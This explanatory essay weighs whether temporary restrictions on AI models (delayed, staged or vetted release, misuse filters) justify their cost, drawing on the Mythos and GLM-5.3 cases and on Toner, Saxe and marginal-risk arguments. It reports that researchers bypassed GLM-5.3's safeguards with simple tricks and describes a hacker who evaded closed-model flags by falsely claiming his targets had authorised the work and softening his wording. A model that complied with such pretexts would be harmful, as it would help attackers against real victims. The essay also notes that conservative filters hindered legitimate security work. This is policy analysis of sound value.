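# Whether temporary AI misuse safeguards are worth their cost when capabilities spread within months

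## What temporary safeguards are and how AI capabilities spread past them

A temporary safeguard is a limit on access to an AI model, or to some of its abilities, that will probably lose its effect once comparable unrestricted models exist. AI companies sometimes keep a new model from the public, or let only some people use its riskiest abilities, even though they expect other companies to release something similar within months. Developers, security specialists and governments disagree about whether such limits do enough good to justify their drawbacks.

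In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build working cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, thought defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models changed the situation. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights are public. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The Chinese company Z.ai announced such a model, GLM-5.3, in August, and by September anyone could download it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it was also strong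 at building complete attacks, and they used simple tricks to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic had expected this from the start. Its restriction could give the people defending software only months of extra time, and the dispute is over whether that time helps them enough to justify making others do without the model.

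### The forms a safeguard takes

Most of the other measures depend on the developer withholding the model's weights. A closed model is one that users reach only through its developer's own service, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Outsiders can still use the model, but they can't run a private copy, retrain it or strip out its protections. Honest outsiders lose something too, since *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) counts independent scrutiny among the benefits of publishing weights.

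Delayed release is the bluntest measure because temporarily withholding a finished model from everyone outside the company blocks good uses as well as bad ones. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile let chosen security partners use the model in controlled environments.

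In a staged release, a developer makes part of a system public immediately and the rest later. The developer can start with smaller versions of a model and move to larger ones, or start with a hosted service and later release downloadable weights. The safeguard at each stage is withholding what comes next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to monitor malicious use and research possible harms. It adds that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A short stage can therefore easily end before the research does.

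Vetted access limits some models, or versions with fewer safeguards, to approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards on, while Claude Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described its Blue and Red tiers and a cyber model for approved users only. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more capable cyber model, again with an application form for security teams. Vetting blocks people who cannot prove who they are and what they want the model for, as well as those the company has not yet approved.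 This gives the company a good deal of power over access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should have a say in who gets early access.

The remaining measures sort requests. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines certain tasks. A misuse classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Instead of blocking certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and the copying of models, Fable 5 passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the ability to carry out the dangerous ones. These filters apply to every user of the public service, and they respond to the subject of a request more reliably than to the intention behind it. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company had set Fable 5's filters conservatively at launch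 and that some legitimate scientific or security work could end up with the weaker model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

Filters depend on the model staying closed. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run alongside the model, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The refusal training is part of the weights, but Bernardi and colleagues cite experiments in which small teams with access to a model's weights cheaply removed its safeguards.

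### How a capability gets out

The most ordinary way for a capability to spread is independent development, in which another company trains its own model and reaches the same ability without copying anything or breaking any rule. This may not require a new base model. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, that every improvement came from further training, and that skill at cyberattacks "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, since Axios reported that it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploitation, which means going from finding a flaw to using it.

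Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only a customer account and many queries, so withholding a model's weights does not prevent it, but delaying the model's release does for as long as the delay lasts. How much capability distillation transfers is disputed. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true some months before but was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as the counterexample.

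Capabilities also spread through leaks and theft, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. The image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to go from hosted service to open weights in stages, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Meta's language model Llama appeared online without a break-in, one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. A state or rival company that breaks into a developer's network can steal the weights too, and the public may never hear of it.

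An approved user can also resell access by sharing a login or running other people's requests through a legitimate account. The model itself stays with the developer, who can still see the requests and close the account if it notices the resale. Resale is the only one of the five routes that leaves the developer a way to cut off access.

The last route is open-weight release, where a developer publishes the model's weights on purpose. Nobody can undo this decision. When a company finds that people are abusing a closed model, it can tighten a filter, ban a customer or switch the model off, because every request passes through its machines. A downloaded copy can run on someone else's machine without contacting the developer. The developer can take down the original page, but people who already have copies can still use, alter and repost them. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not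 control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

A safeguard lasts until the first developer with a comparable model decides to publish it, so its lifespan depends very little on the company that applies it. Bernardi and colleagues expect decisions about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers rises. They mention the French company Mistral, which released some model weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine moderation themselves.

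### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner thinks that the control of nuclear material is a misleading model for keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands, though it is the familiar one for dangerous technologies. Her reason is that a policy can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever systems are the most advanced at the moment, so a government that wants to know how fast the field is moving can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as giving a novice enough help to hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching it keeps dropping. Toner compares this to a world where the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil would be enough and inspectors would have to watch everyone with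 a large plot of land.

Misuse safeguards are meant to block access to a fixed level of capability, such as the level needed to attack a power grid. That level remains dangerous even when better models exist elsewhere, so the safeguards are temporary because they protect only until models without them reach it.

The mechanism behind the falling cost is the subject of Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Write *i* for the money a developer spends on computing for training, *b* for the number of operations this buys, and *p* for the performance of the finished model. Hardware prices turn money into operations, $b = f_h(i)$, and algorithms turn operations into performance, $p = f_a(b)$, so that

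$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Over time, the money needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model over time, which they call the performance effect.

Their main example is a program that sorts photographs into categories with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Improvements in hardware and algorithms roughly account for the drop. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and the number of operations needed halves every nine months, then over four years hardware would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of about 40, taking $1,000 down to about $6. Training costs for language models, which are much larger, have also fallen. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years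 later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

The access effect limits how long a safeguard works. Because of the performance effect, the company that applied it will usually have a stronger model by the time it stops working. The leaders also keep raising their spending (AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021), which widens their advantage further. In principle, they can use the stronger model for defence, by finding software flaws before anyone finds them with the weaker one. Toner accepts that this works to some extent in some cases, but not well enough to base a whole policy on. It also depends on further improvements being useful. Where a somewhat better model is no more useful than a good one, as with reading handwritten digits, Pilz and colleagues expect the followers to catch up and the lead to shrink.

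Their model gives the order in which developers reach an ability, but not how many months separate them. They call their curves conceptual and make no claims about the slopes. In its simplest form, the model also assumes that everyone trains their own AI models. An open-weight release lets people get an ability earlier than that order implies, because someone who could never have paid for the training has to pay only for the hardware to run the released model.

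### GPT-2, and three lengths of time

The early precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, the company at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November, nine months after the announcement. By then, students in Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group had published a similar model in August. OpenAI's final account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reported minimal evidence of misuse and concluded that staged release would mainly affect attackers of low and middling skill. It called secrecy no longer a valid strategy because motivated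 people could replicate the results anyway. It still recommended that the field build on staged release, with standing agreements for sharing models and better communication between laboratories; before the announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon others would publish something similar. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the delay helped, since criminals might also have left GPT-2 alone if it was too crude to be of much use to them.

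The nine months were OpenAI's own schedule, not a measure of how long attackers had to wait or how long anyone needed to prepare. People arguing about a "head start" still tend to confuse these periods. They usually quote the lag, which is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability. One advantage of the lag is that it can be estimated from release dates and test scores.

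A safeguard delays attackers only until they obtain a substitute, meaning any other route to the restricted ability. This delay can be much shorter than the lag. A spy agency with stolen weights already has a substitute, as does a criminal who finds a rival company's closed model with weaker filters. The delay can also be longer than the lag. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses an attack on the Firefox browser that researchers at Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The attack could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a prepared website, but a real attacker would still have had to set up the site and get victims to visit it. People with no technical skill wait longer still, until somebody sells them an easy tool. Solaiman and colleagues thought in 2019 that such a tool would be a substantial threat, but that it was hard to predict when it would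 appear.

The time defenders need to put a protection in place depends mostly on the protection. A programmer may repair a flaw in days, but the repair protects nobody until users install it. Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, which are among Toner's examples of useful preparation, take far longer. Defenders can start earlier if a developer warns them or shares the model with them before release, but neither step changes the lag before the capability spreads.

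Suppose a company restricts a model in January and an open-weight equivalent appears in July, a lag of six months. A government that steals a copy in February has waited only one month, while a petty fraudster who needs a packaged tool has to wait until October. A software fix that takes three months to write and install would be in place before the fraudster has the tool, but after the government has the model. Replacing vulnerable hospital equipment might take two years, which would be too late to protect against either of them, even if the lag were a year.

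## The case for restriction: a delay gives society time to prepare

People who defend temporary safeguards usually agree that the safeguards will stop working. Their case rests on what everyone else can do before then. Toner makes this case in steps, first conceding most of what advocates of much tougher controls believe.

Toner accepts that AI with strong coding and research skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that enough people would try, and that society can't reliably stop them at present. She thinks many people who accept all this are probably wrong to conclude that governments must keep the dangerous models out of circulation for good. The cost of a given ability falls so fast that a government enforcing a permanent ban could be policing gaming laptops within a couple of years. She expects such a regime to be "both ineffective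 and freedom-damaging".

Opponents of these bans often think that this settles the matter. It doesn't, because the attacks are just as likely whether or not a ban would have worked. Toner's alternative is to use the gap between the best models and the widely available ones. During that gap, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and attackers can't yet do it. She calls this the adaptation buffer. If $t_f$ is the date when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and $t_w$ is the date when it becomes widely available, the length of the buffer is

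$$B = t_w - t_f.$$

Suppose testers foresee a dangerous ability in January, a closed model has it in April, and an open-weight model has it in October. Defenders then have nine months to prepare. They would have a year if the open-weight model came three months later or the testers saw the danger three months sooner. Toner supports both earlier warning and limited efforts to delay wide availability, and she counts the existing habit of keeping the newest models private as useful "precautionary friction". A company can't control when a competitor publishes an equivalent model, but it can avoid bringing that date forward by restricting its own. In this example, publishing the closed model's weights in April would have left defenders only three months.

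Earlier warning takes nothing away from legitimate users. Toner's example is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered that enough warning to start preparing.

Her suggestions for using the time include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, planning for recovery from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. Most of them don't require a powerful AI model, but some do, such as building the best models' skills into defensive software before attackers get the same skills. That is roughly the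 aim of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders.

Toner acknowledges that this could fail. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, international turmoil and AI systems that people may lose control of. Preparation could fail against even a single threat if the buffer is very short, or if infrastructure operators find it extremely hard to change how they work. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. GLM-5.3 is a reason to take this last possibility seriously, since its improvement came entirely from further training of an existing base model. However, Z.ai is a well-equipped AI company, and a criminal gang would find such training harder.

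### Adapting to an ability that will spread anyway

Toner's list doesn't explain how to find the right measures for a particular threat. Bernardi and colleagues offer a method that divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Filters, vetted access and staged release act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes the ability will spread and acts on the last three. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

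One of their examples is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A criminal might use a new model to write such messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get into its files.

The company can try to avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The state can help by making punishment likely enough to deter people. Defence applies once the messages arrive. The company trains its staff to recognise them, installs software that flags suspicious ones, and limits the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy applies if all this has failed and the criminal is selling the files to a foreign government. False documents planted among the real ones would make the files less useful to the buyer. The buyer may also need people with practical know-how that isn't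 written down, so the company's own government can make it less attractive for them to work abroad.

A well-run company could do most of this in a few months, and the approval rule would work equally well against messages written by a person. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest measures that look slower, such as preparing for attacks on infrastructure with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. A short restriction is therefore more useful against some threats than others, even if everybody uses the time well. Bernardi and colleagues include these measures to show how their method works and do not claim that any particular one is good.

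"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. It describes adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Restricted release helps most obviously with identifying risks, since the developer can watch how a limited group uses the model. Carrying out a response is more likely to stall, because enough people have to understand the problem, the responsible institutions need money and technical skill, and some responses require countries to cooperate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments can start early, though starting is easier than following through. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

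### The case for lasting denial

If some defences take decades, a few months of preparation will not produce them, which is a good reason to take seriously the position that Toner rejects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states, much as they do with enriched uranium. Governments would track advanced chips through sales licences and inspections, and the chips could check their location and shut down if smuggled. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft, train the models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need riskier capabilities.

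The authors support restriction because they think AI often helps attackers more than defenders. They would let a technology spread freely where it favours defence, and limit it where it favours attack and the harm could be catastrophic. They put biology in the second group because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. They also include infrastructure, where an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A browser like Chrome gets frequent updates, but the software in a power station may go unpatched for years or even decades because the plant can't stop running, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment only works with the old version.

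This is a strong argument that some defences will not be ready in time, but a much weaker one that denial can last. Toner thinks chip controls could be realistic against clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but useless against someone with eight in a basement. As costs fall, an ability that once required such a cluster comes within reach of the person with eight chips. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that published weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction would be "irreversibly proliferated". If the same holds for hacking, lasting denial of GLM-5.3's abilities was already impossible by September 2026.

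In biology, there may still be dangerous capabilities to keep from spreading. One proposal is an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Every country with a capable developer would have to enforce the ban, which would be difficult, but the benefit would be large. Mcmurchie (2026) explains why in a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, arguing that safety improvements in later models do nothing for the copies already in circulation, and that biological abilities that are deadly now will still be deadly in 2035.

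The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner reports that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, better protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders to adapt. She has little objection to this. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to keep secrets from a superpower. The security needed to do so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

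### What a delay might achieve without any preparation

A restriction might be worthwhile even if defenders waste the whole delay, because it prevents the crimes that people would have committed with the model during that time. This argument is strongest when harm occurs steadily. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of others without their consent, and to make child abuse material. Releasing those models a year later would have prevented a year of this abuse, provided that the abusers had no other tool.

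The argument is weaker for a single planned attack. A group that wants to black out a city and is prepared to wait will do it in October instead of April. The delay gives the police longer to find the group, but it is worth less than preventing the attack. The value of the extra months therefore depends on who is waiting and what they would do. There also has to be some harm to avoid, and in the case of GPT-2 there may have been hardly any. The argument is also hard to check, because nobody can count the attacks that a restriction prevented.

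A delay might also provide friction. Most people who would misuse a model are not spies, and an identity check or a filter that is hard to bypass may be enough to make them give up. Hendrycks and colleagues favour strict safeguards for new anonymous accounts and looser ones for verified researchers. They cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around the safeguards before one succeeded, and a company can cut off a customer who keeps trying. They admit that a powerful state would get past all of this, but that worries them less because they think terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons.

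The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway complicates the argument for restriction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, so a capable model might have helped it a good deal. But it was also determined enough to produce a chemical weapon, and a group like that would probably look for another model if the first one refused. The extra effort that safeguards impose stops people who lack both skill and commitment. It also does less against hacking than against biological weapons, because some of the most capable hackers attack constantly. North Korea, for example, has stolen billions of dollars through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft.

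A third argument is that today's safeguards give companies practice for later models, which will probably be more dangerous. A company that has never run a misuse filter on a large public service would have to learn how when mistakes could do more harm. Anthropic provides some evidence for this. It has concluded from its own work that its filters are not yet good enough for its next models, and it is better to find that out early. However, practice at filtering only helps with closed models.

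Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks such practice also spreads between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this. The mechanism is plausible among companies that compete for the same people, but it is less clear why it would influence Z.ai.

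### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

Amodei published that essay on 30 November 2026. It contained several decisions, which some of the press confused. The six-week delay is to a model's training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to the model's public release.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. It is moving more than 100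 technical employees to this and related work. No incident prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year.

The pause in general release is a separate decision. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were below the standard more capable models require. The pause has no set end date and doesn't affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

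Anthropic's remaining decision is that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for work on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. He suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), who wants the whole AI race stopped, was close to speechless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* at how short 14 days was.

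Only the pause in general release is the kind of misuse safeguard at issue, because it keeps a finished model from the public, some of whom might use it to do harm. The 14-day wait restrains Anthropic itself. The training delay postpones the model for everyone, including Anthropic, although better protection of the weights would also make theft harder.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. It is low partly because research continues during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a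 footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The two claims are compatible because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's next model, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

The 14-day wait does better on the same measure. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence.

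None of these figures measures how long a would-be attacker has to wait for access to a model that already exists, or what defenders do in the meantime. They also leave out any benefit from better-protected weights and any effect of the pause in general release. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model three days later than it otherwise would have, then keeps it from the public for four months while it improves the filters. The dangerous capabilities have arrived only three days late, but a hospital's security team may have had four extra months to prepare, if no other company released an equivalent first.

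## The case against: attackers lose little and defenders lose more

Critics of temporary safeguards think they usually do more harm than good, because skilled attackers can get a substitute for the restricted model while many defenders have to go without. For example, a restriction that keeps a model from criminals for four months also keeps it from most hospitals. A hospital's security team benefits from those months only if it has approved access, or if someone with access fixes the software the hospital uses.

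Joshua Saxe makes the fullest version of this argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July 2026. He worked as a contractor for DARPA and the National Security Agency, then spent four years at Meta, where he became technical lead for AI security. According to ChinaTalk, a policy podcast that interviewed him, he has since co-founded Abundant Security. A security start-up probably wants access to the best models, so he may benefit from the policy he recommends.

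### Saxe's argument

The same model can find software flaws for attackers to exploit or for defenders to fix. Saxe concludes that the effect of a release depends on who adopts the model, how they use it and how quickly. He thinks defenders start with some advantages. They far outnumber attackers and own far more of the chips that run AI models. They also control the software under attack, so a company can check its code with AI before criminals see it.

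Defenders also have more to gain than attackers. Saxe recalls in an earlier post, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, that whenever one of his employers paid testers to break into its network, they succeeded to an alarming degree. If skilled attackers can already get in almost anywhere, learning of new flaws helps them little. Defenders never have enough people to clear their backlog of weak points, and Saxe hopes they will eventually have a hundred AI agents for every human engineer.

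He argues that if a shortage of new flaws had been holding attackers back, AI that finds flaws should have caused a surge in break-ins, but by mid-2026 he had seen no sign of one. Criminals had also been able to write scam messages with AI for several years without transforming their business.

Saxe also doubts that serious attackers lose much when a model is restricted. They are unlikely to rely on a closed model, because its developer watches for abuse and can block them. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and an attacker can remove a model's safety training and train it further for hacking, which may make it more useful than the closed one. He therefore wants developers to offer their best cyber models widely, monitor for abuse, and respond to it quickly.

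Saxe doesn't think vetted access is enough, because turning a model into reliable defensive tools takes a lot of experiment by a lot of people. He wants junior engineers, open-source volunteers and graduate students to have the best models too. Academics did much of the early work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. People worried that fuzzing would help criminals, as would Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. Saxe thinks openness turned out to be right in both cases. He accepts that locking down a model may one day make sense, but wants evidence first.

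### Replies to Saxe

If an open-weight model a few months behind the best is good enough for attackers, it should be fairly useful to defenders too, so neither side would lose much from a restriction. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in with a Chinese open-weight model after closed models refused to help. Defenders lose more only if the last few months of progress matter more to them than to attackers. That could be true, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender wants to find them all, but Saxe doesn't show it.

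Defenders' advantage in people and chips also helps less than it appears to, because the most vulnerable organizations mostly have little of either. Saxe himself told ChinaTalk that a big financial firm may have hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have one IT person and a colleague who has picked up some security. Google can check its browser before shipping it, but the hospital has to wait for other companies to fix its software and then find time to install the fixes. Saxe calls the rollout of defensive AI "bottlenecked and high-friction". If everyone gets a model on the same day, attackers can start using it on the hospital long before the hospital has caught up. Early access for defenders protects their advantage of checking code before criminals can.

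AI may also help attackers who can already break into any single target, by letting them attack many more. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that skilled labour has been scarce, so attackers have saved tailored attacks for valuable targets and used generic ones on the rest. An AI agent can tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and the attacker makes a profit even if only a few succeed. Small firms that were never worth a skilled hacker's time may therefore face tailored attacks. However, Zhuo and colleagues reach a policy position close to Saxe's. They think developers' safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model, so defenders need AI that can attack.

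The lack of a surge in break-ins is weaker evidence than Saxe's July post suggests, as he more or less admits in the interview. He sees no reason for a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte does, and says that the lack of large damage so far doesn't mean it won't come. He suggests that policymakers imagine that nothing changes in a third of possible futures, crime gets somewhat worse in another third, and attackers suddenly have large numbers of AI agents in the last third. Anyone who takes the last third seriously has a reason to want a few months of warning.

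The claim that attackers avoid monitored services is wrong about at least some opportunistic attackers, meaning those who act only when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get. It may be right about spy agencies and the better criminal groups. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. He often gave only vague instructions and left the AI to find the weaknesses and write the attack code. The security firm OALABS identified him because he had edited his CV on a hacked server he was using for the attacks.

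He told the models that his targets had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he phrased the request less aggressively and carried on.

This is a problem for Saxe, whose plan depends on monitoring, and equally for people who trust filters on a public model, since an honest tester and a criminal can type the same words. The hacker would have found it harder to talk his way into using a model that was withheld from the public or available only to verified customers. Uren, however, argues that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on his own machine, so trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". We can't tell from one careless hacker how common such people are, and the careful ones are harder to find.

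CEPA, a think tank that shares Saxe's view, writes that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. Supporters of temporary safeguards aim only for delay, so the two sides disagree about how long the delay lasts and what it is worth.

### Judging a release against its substitutes

Saxe's point about open-weight models is an example of a more general rule. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models and older tools. As a formula,

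$$M = R_{\text{release}} - R_{\text{baseline}},$$

where $R_{\text{release}}$ is the expected harm if the developer releases the model and $R_{\text{baseline}}$ is the expected harm if it doesn't. If criminals would commit 100 break-ins a month with a new model and 90 without it, its marginal risk is 10 break-ins a month.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" has 25 authors, including academics from Princeton and Stanford and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Those three organisations gain from openness, though all the authors wrote in a personal capacity. The paper says that anyone who warns of a danger should name the attacker and the method, describe the existing risk and defences, and then show how much risk open models add, how easily new defences could deal with it, and which assumptions the answer depends on. It checks seven earlier studies of misuse and finds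 the analysis incomplete in six.

The method doesn't always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models made these much easier to produce and nobody had a good defence.

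The rule implies that a temporary restriction is worth less as substitutes improve. When an equally good open-weight model makes 100 break-ins a month possible anyway, releasing the restricted model adds no risk, and the restriction has only drawbacks. Some of its value may be gone before it starts. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, scored 66.6%. On this measure, the restriction withheld only the 16.5-point difference. That difference is still large, since Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6. The test also covers only part of what an attack involves.

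Kapoor and colleagues' low figure for software flaws dates from February 2024 and is now a poor guide. Saxe says that two years before his interview, models could manage perhaps half of the first step of an attack, but can now carry out the whole attack. Their assessment also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Vetted access is meant to preserve that advantage in access. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it.

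A company that drops its protections may add to the risk of misuse even if a rival's equally capable model is already unprotected. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that doing so adds no risk only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold and the other two are questionable. Someone who knows only the famous chatbots, or can't set up an open-weight model, may never switch.

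#### How small increases add up

Measuring marginal risk is most misleading when each new model becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose twenty releases in a row each add 5% to the number of break-ins. Every developer can truthfully say its model made little difference, but break-ins have risen to more than two and a half times their original number. In the January 2025 edition of their safety report, Bengio and colleagues wanted companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring what each model adds.

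The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with technology from before modern AI, such as that of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. Only the older baseline would show the rise in break-ins. The problem is worse for open weights, because nobody can recall them if the total risk turns out too high. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using one open-weight release to justify the next as "a slippery slope".

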